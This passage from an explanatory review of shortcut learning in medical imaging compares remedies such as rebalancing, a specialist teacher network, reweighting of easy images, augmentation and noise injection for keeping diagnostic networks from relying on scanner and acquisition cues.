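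Rebalancing mainly stopped the network from using the cue. After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still recognise the filter from the disease features with 80% accuracy, compared with 84% after ordinary training. With both remedies, accuracy fell to 55%, close to guessing.

With either rebalancing or the combination, the AUC on the original test sets stayed at 0.99 for the retinal scans and rose from 0.79 to 0.88 for the X-rays. However, the baseline was a network trained on heavily skewed data, and the tests included no images from another hospital. The remedies also address only the cue that has a label, and on the retinal scans they clearly helped only when the cue matched the diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

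### Learning from a teacher that hasn't seen the cue

Boland and colleagues need no label for each image, but they do need a small set of images without the cue. They train a "specialist teacher" on this set and then train a second network, the student, on the larger, contaminated set. Probes at several depths of both networks predict the disease. The student learns to match the correct labels and also to match the teacher's predictions at each depth:

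loss = error on the labels + Σᵢ KL(student's prediction at layer i, teacher's prediction at layer i).

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It therefore penalizes a student whose first layers produce very confident predictions, as happened with the noise cue, if the teacher's predictions at that depth are still uncertain.

In the main experiment, the teacher trained on 20% of the images, and a planted cue matched the label in every image the student trained on. The table shows results for detecting a collapsed lung in CheXpert. The gap is the difference in detection rates between ill patients whose films fit the training pattern and those whose films don't. The external AUC comes from MIMIC-CXR films without a planted cue. CutMix, a common form of augmentation, replaces part of each training image with a patch from another.

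| Training | Gap, noise | Gap, fixed square | External AUC, noise | External AUC, fixed square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted cue | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| CutMix | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Specialist teacher | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

CutMix helped against the square, which a patch can cover, but did little against noise, which remains in the rest of the image. The teacher helped with both. The remaining gap for noise is partly due to image damage, since even the network trained without a cue had a gap of 0.13. On skin photographs, the teacher reduced the gap for noise to 0.07, about the same as for the squares, so a diffuse cue isn't always harder to counter.

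The student trained with noise did only slightly worse on CheXpert films without a planted cue, with an AUC of 0.741 compared with 0.754 for the network trained on clean films. Its gain also held on the external dataset, MIMIC-CXR. Those films didn't contain the planted cue, so the test shows that the student had learned signs of a collapsed lung, but not that it would ignore a real hospital's traces. When a cue matches every label, the training data alone can't distinguish the cue from the disease, so the comparison with CutMix is uneven because only the student had help from clean images.

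Real acquisition traces make the teacher's training set harder to assemble, because every film comes from some machine. Researchers would need films in which the machine is unrelated to the diagnosis, which again requires records of which machine took each film. Small errors in this set matter, because the student did noticeably worse when the noise appeared in just 5% of the teacher's films with a collapsed lung. A square in varying positions did little harm even at 15%. A teacher trained on only 56 skin photographs still reduced the gap, and a teacher trained on films from a different hospital also worked, though it needed more of them.

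### Is there one layer to fix?

Guidance at the final layer alone was much less effective, leaving a gap of 0.83 for noise and 0.66 for the fixed square. Guiding five randomly chosen layers in each round of training worked about as well as guiding all 17.

*There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024) identified specific layers where a shortcut's features appear, at a depth related to the cue's visual complexity. Tsoy and Konstantinov later studied which layers cause the loss of accuracy. They divided networks into six blocks and trained some on clean images and others on images with a misleading cue. No single block accounted for the whole loss. Early blocks mostly picked up the cue, while later blocks mostly lost the features needed for the real task.

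The layers involved also varied. One small transformer picked up a digit planted in the corner mainly in its second and third blocks, but the link between sex and hair colour in celebrity photographs mainly in its fifth. Tsoy concludes that remedies aimed at particular layers should be tailored to the dataset and the type of network, and doubts that a general method is feasible.

That doubt is well founded for the methods Tsoy tested, which freeze certain layers or change how fast they learn. It applies less to the specialist teacher, which doesn't depend on choosing the right layer and worked with several types of convolutional network. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a probe can show where a cue first becomes readable even if the damage arises across many layers.

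### Distrusting images that are too easy

Nikolay Dagaev and colleagues assume only that shortcuts are simple. Their paper, *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021), is an early direct comparison of a localised and a distributed cue. They trained networks to separate each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 categories, after adding a cue to 30% of the training images. The cue was either a line of three pixels in the corner or a faint noise mask over the whole image.

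They first trained a very small network, with a single convolutional layer of four filters. If it gave the correct category a probability p, the image received the weight

w = 1 − p

when they trained the large network. An image that the small network got right with 99% confidence had a weight of 0.01, and one with 60% confidence had a weight of 0.40, so the second counted 40 times as much.

The weights separated images with a cue from those without one about equally well for both cues, with 91.5% accuracy for the line and 90.4% for the mask. Weights from a large network reached only 70.0%, the same as always answering "no cue". The team then tested the large network on images with the right cue for their category (congruent), with the other category's cue (incongruent) and with no cue. After ordinary training, accuracy was very high on congruent images and low on incongruent ones. After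 weighted training, accuracy was similarly high on all three sets for both cues, though slightly lower on congruent images than after ordinary training.

This is encouraging for distributed cues, but the experiment favoured the method in two ways. First, most training images had no cue, while every medical image carries some acquisition trace, and Müller and colleagues warn that the method may fail when many images contain the shortcut. Second, each category's mask was always the same, so a weighted sum of the pixels could detect it. Without a ReLU or similar step, the small network could not have measured grain that differs from image to image, so it could miss such a trace even though the large network detects it.

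Boland's team tested a related method, Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to images that a first network gets wrong. With noise that matched the label 95% of the time, the gap was 0.98, no better than the 0.94 from ordinary training. Dagaev's team acknowledges that there is no sure way to choose the small network. If that network is too capable, images with useful evidence also get less weight, so the method helped less with easy pairs such as frogs and ships. The team did not test the method on images from another source.

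### Why randomising can work where deleting fails

Deleting pixels leaves the cue just as reliable in the pixels that remain. Randomising can make it unreliable everywhere at once. Suppose someone brightens or darkens each training image by a random amount, the same for all its pixels, with standard deviation τ. In the averaging model, the separation becomes

d′ = 2ε/√(σ²/n + τ²).

When ε/σ = 0.01, adding a random overall brightness shift to each image with standard deviation τ = 0.1σ, or five grey levels if σ is 50, reduces d′ from 4.48 to 0.20 and the AUC from 0.999 to 0.56. This works without knowing which hospital's films are brighter, but the random change has to resemble the cue. Independent noise of the same strength in every pixel would leave the AUC at 0.999, and a random overall brightness shift wouldn't hide a cue that brightens one half of the image and darkens the other. If the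 disease also changes the overall brightness, that evidence is lost too.

Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, applied this idea to race. They randomly rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees in either direction, sheared them by up to 45 degrees, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and added a fisheye distortion. These changes make shapes, proportions and positions, such as the height of the collarbones, less reliable as cues, but largely preserve contrast.

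When networks were trained and tested on distorted X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the AUC for recognising race fell from 0.954 to 0.826 for Black patients, from 0.950 to 0.821 for White patients and from 0.937 to 0.712 for Asian patients. For sex, it fell only from 0.992 to 0.986. Part of the drop may have occurred because the distorted test images were harder to classify.

The team had applied histogram equalisation to all films, which spreads each film's grey levels evenly over the scale. This should remove most of the differences in grey-level counts that Burns and colleagues found, yet the networks still recognised race in the undistorted films with an AUC of about 0.95.

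Augmentation had a much smaller effect on fairness than on race detection. The average difference in error rate between racial groups, over ten findings, fell from 0.055 to 0.052, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.007 to 0.097 for the second figure. The difference in AUC fell from 0.040 to 0.035 between racial groups but rose from 0.114 to 0.125 between age groups. The average AUC for the findings dropped from 0.744 to 0.724. Wang and colleagues report that the diagnostic network also encoded less demographic information, with similar results on CheXpert. There is therefore fairly good evidence that augmentation weakens the encoding, but only weak evidence that it makes diagnosis fairer.

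Adding noise is a more natural choice against traces left by the device. Mai and Hall (*Noise Injection*, 2025) trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia using only 509 films, all from one regional network in Spain. They randomly added four types of noise during training. The AUC on new films from the same sources fell from 0.886 to 0.858, but on 849 films from Germany and the United States it rose from 0.827 to 0.879.

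Performance on the external set did improve, but a difference between collections could have raised the score, because the COVID-19 and pneumonia films in that set also came from different collections. The benefit shrank when the two classes in the training data came from unrelated hospitals, and a large gap between internal and external performance then remained, even with noise.

Some researchers who outline structures in brain scans randomise far more. They generate training images from maps of the anatomy, giving each structure a random brightness and adding artefacts well beyond those of real scanners (*Deep infant brain segmentation from multi-contrast MRI*, 2025). According to *TimeLesSeg* (2026), the hope is that any real scanner will fall within the range the network has trained on. This can only cover variation that the generator produces. It also suits outlining better than diagnosis,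 because random brightness would hide a disease whose only sign is a change in brightness.

### Collecting better data

Adding data from more hospitals can make the problem worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained some networks on X-rays from one hospital and others on X-rays from two, then tested them all on X-rays from the same two hospitals. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each hospital and reported the lowest of the four figures. Adding the second hospital lowered that figure in 43% of the 108 settings.

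Disease rates differ between hospitals, so the hospital becomes a clue to the diagnosis. In 37 of the 47 settings that got worse, accuracy rose for patients whom this clue classifies correctly and fell for the others, which is strong evidence of a shortcut. Still, the lowest accuracies were poor throughout, with a median of 0.16 for pneumonia, and they depend on the model's threshold.

Discarding films until both hospitals had the same disease rate often helped, but in some settings training on the balanced data gave a lower worst-group accuracy than training on films from a single hospital. Balancing also lowers apparent performance. When Zech and colleagues equalised the pneumonia rates, the internal AUC was much lower than with the most skewed data, though much of the lost performance had probably come from the shortcut rather than from detecting pneumonia.

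Varying the devices within each diagnosis is therefore better than just adding devices. Each machine should supply images of both ill and healthy patients, in proportions that are similar across machines. Hospitals can't always arrange this, since the sickest patients need a bedside machine, but they could alternate between equivalent machines. Tissue slides are easier because a laboratory can scan the same slide on several machines, whereas repeating an X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation.

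Standardising acquisition, for example with one protocol and one file format, reduces the traces it leaves in images. But a network trained on the standardised images may then do poorly on others. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues trained a COVID-19 network on films from a single model of machine, and its performance fell to chance on films from another model. Where differences remain, a correction such as Lotter's separate thresholds for each X-ray view can make errors less unequal without retraining.

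Even with these methods, a model still needs testing at the hospital that will use it, particularly since Yang and colleagues found that fairness gaps at one hospital don't reliably predict those at another. Compton and colleagues recommend checking subgroups and several kinds of shift between training and test data, because an overall average can hide a group that the model systematically gets wrong. To measure a detection rate of 80% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs about 250 patients with the disease. If 5% of films show the disease, that means about 5,000 films, and as many again for each group the hospital wants to check separately. The hospital would also have to repeat the test after replacing a machine or its software, since either could change the trace.
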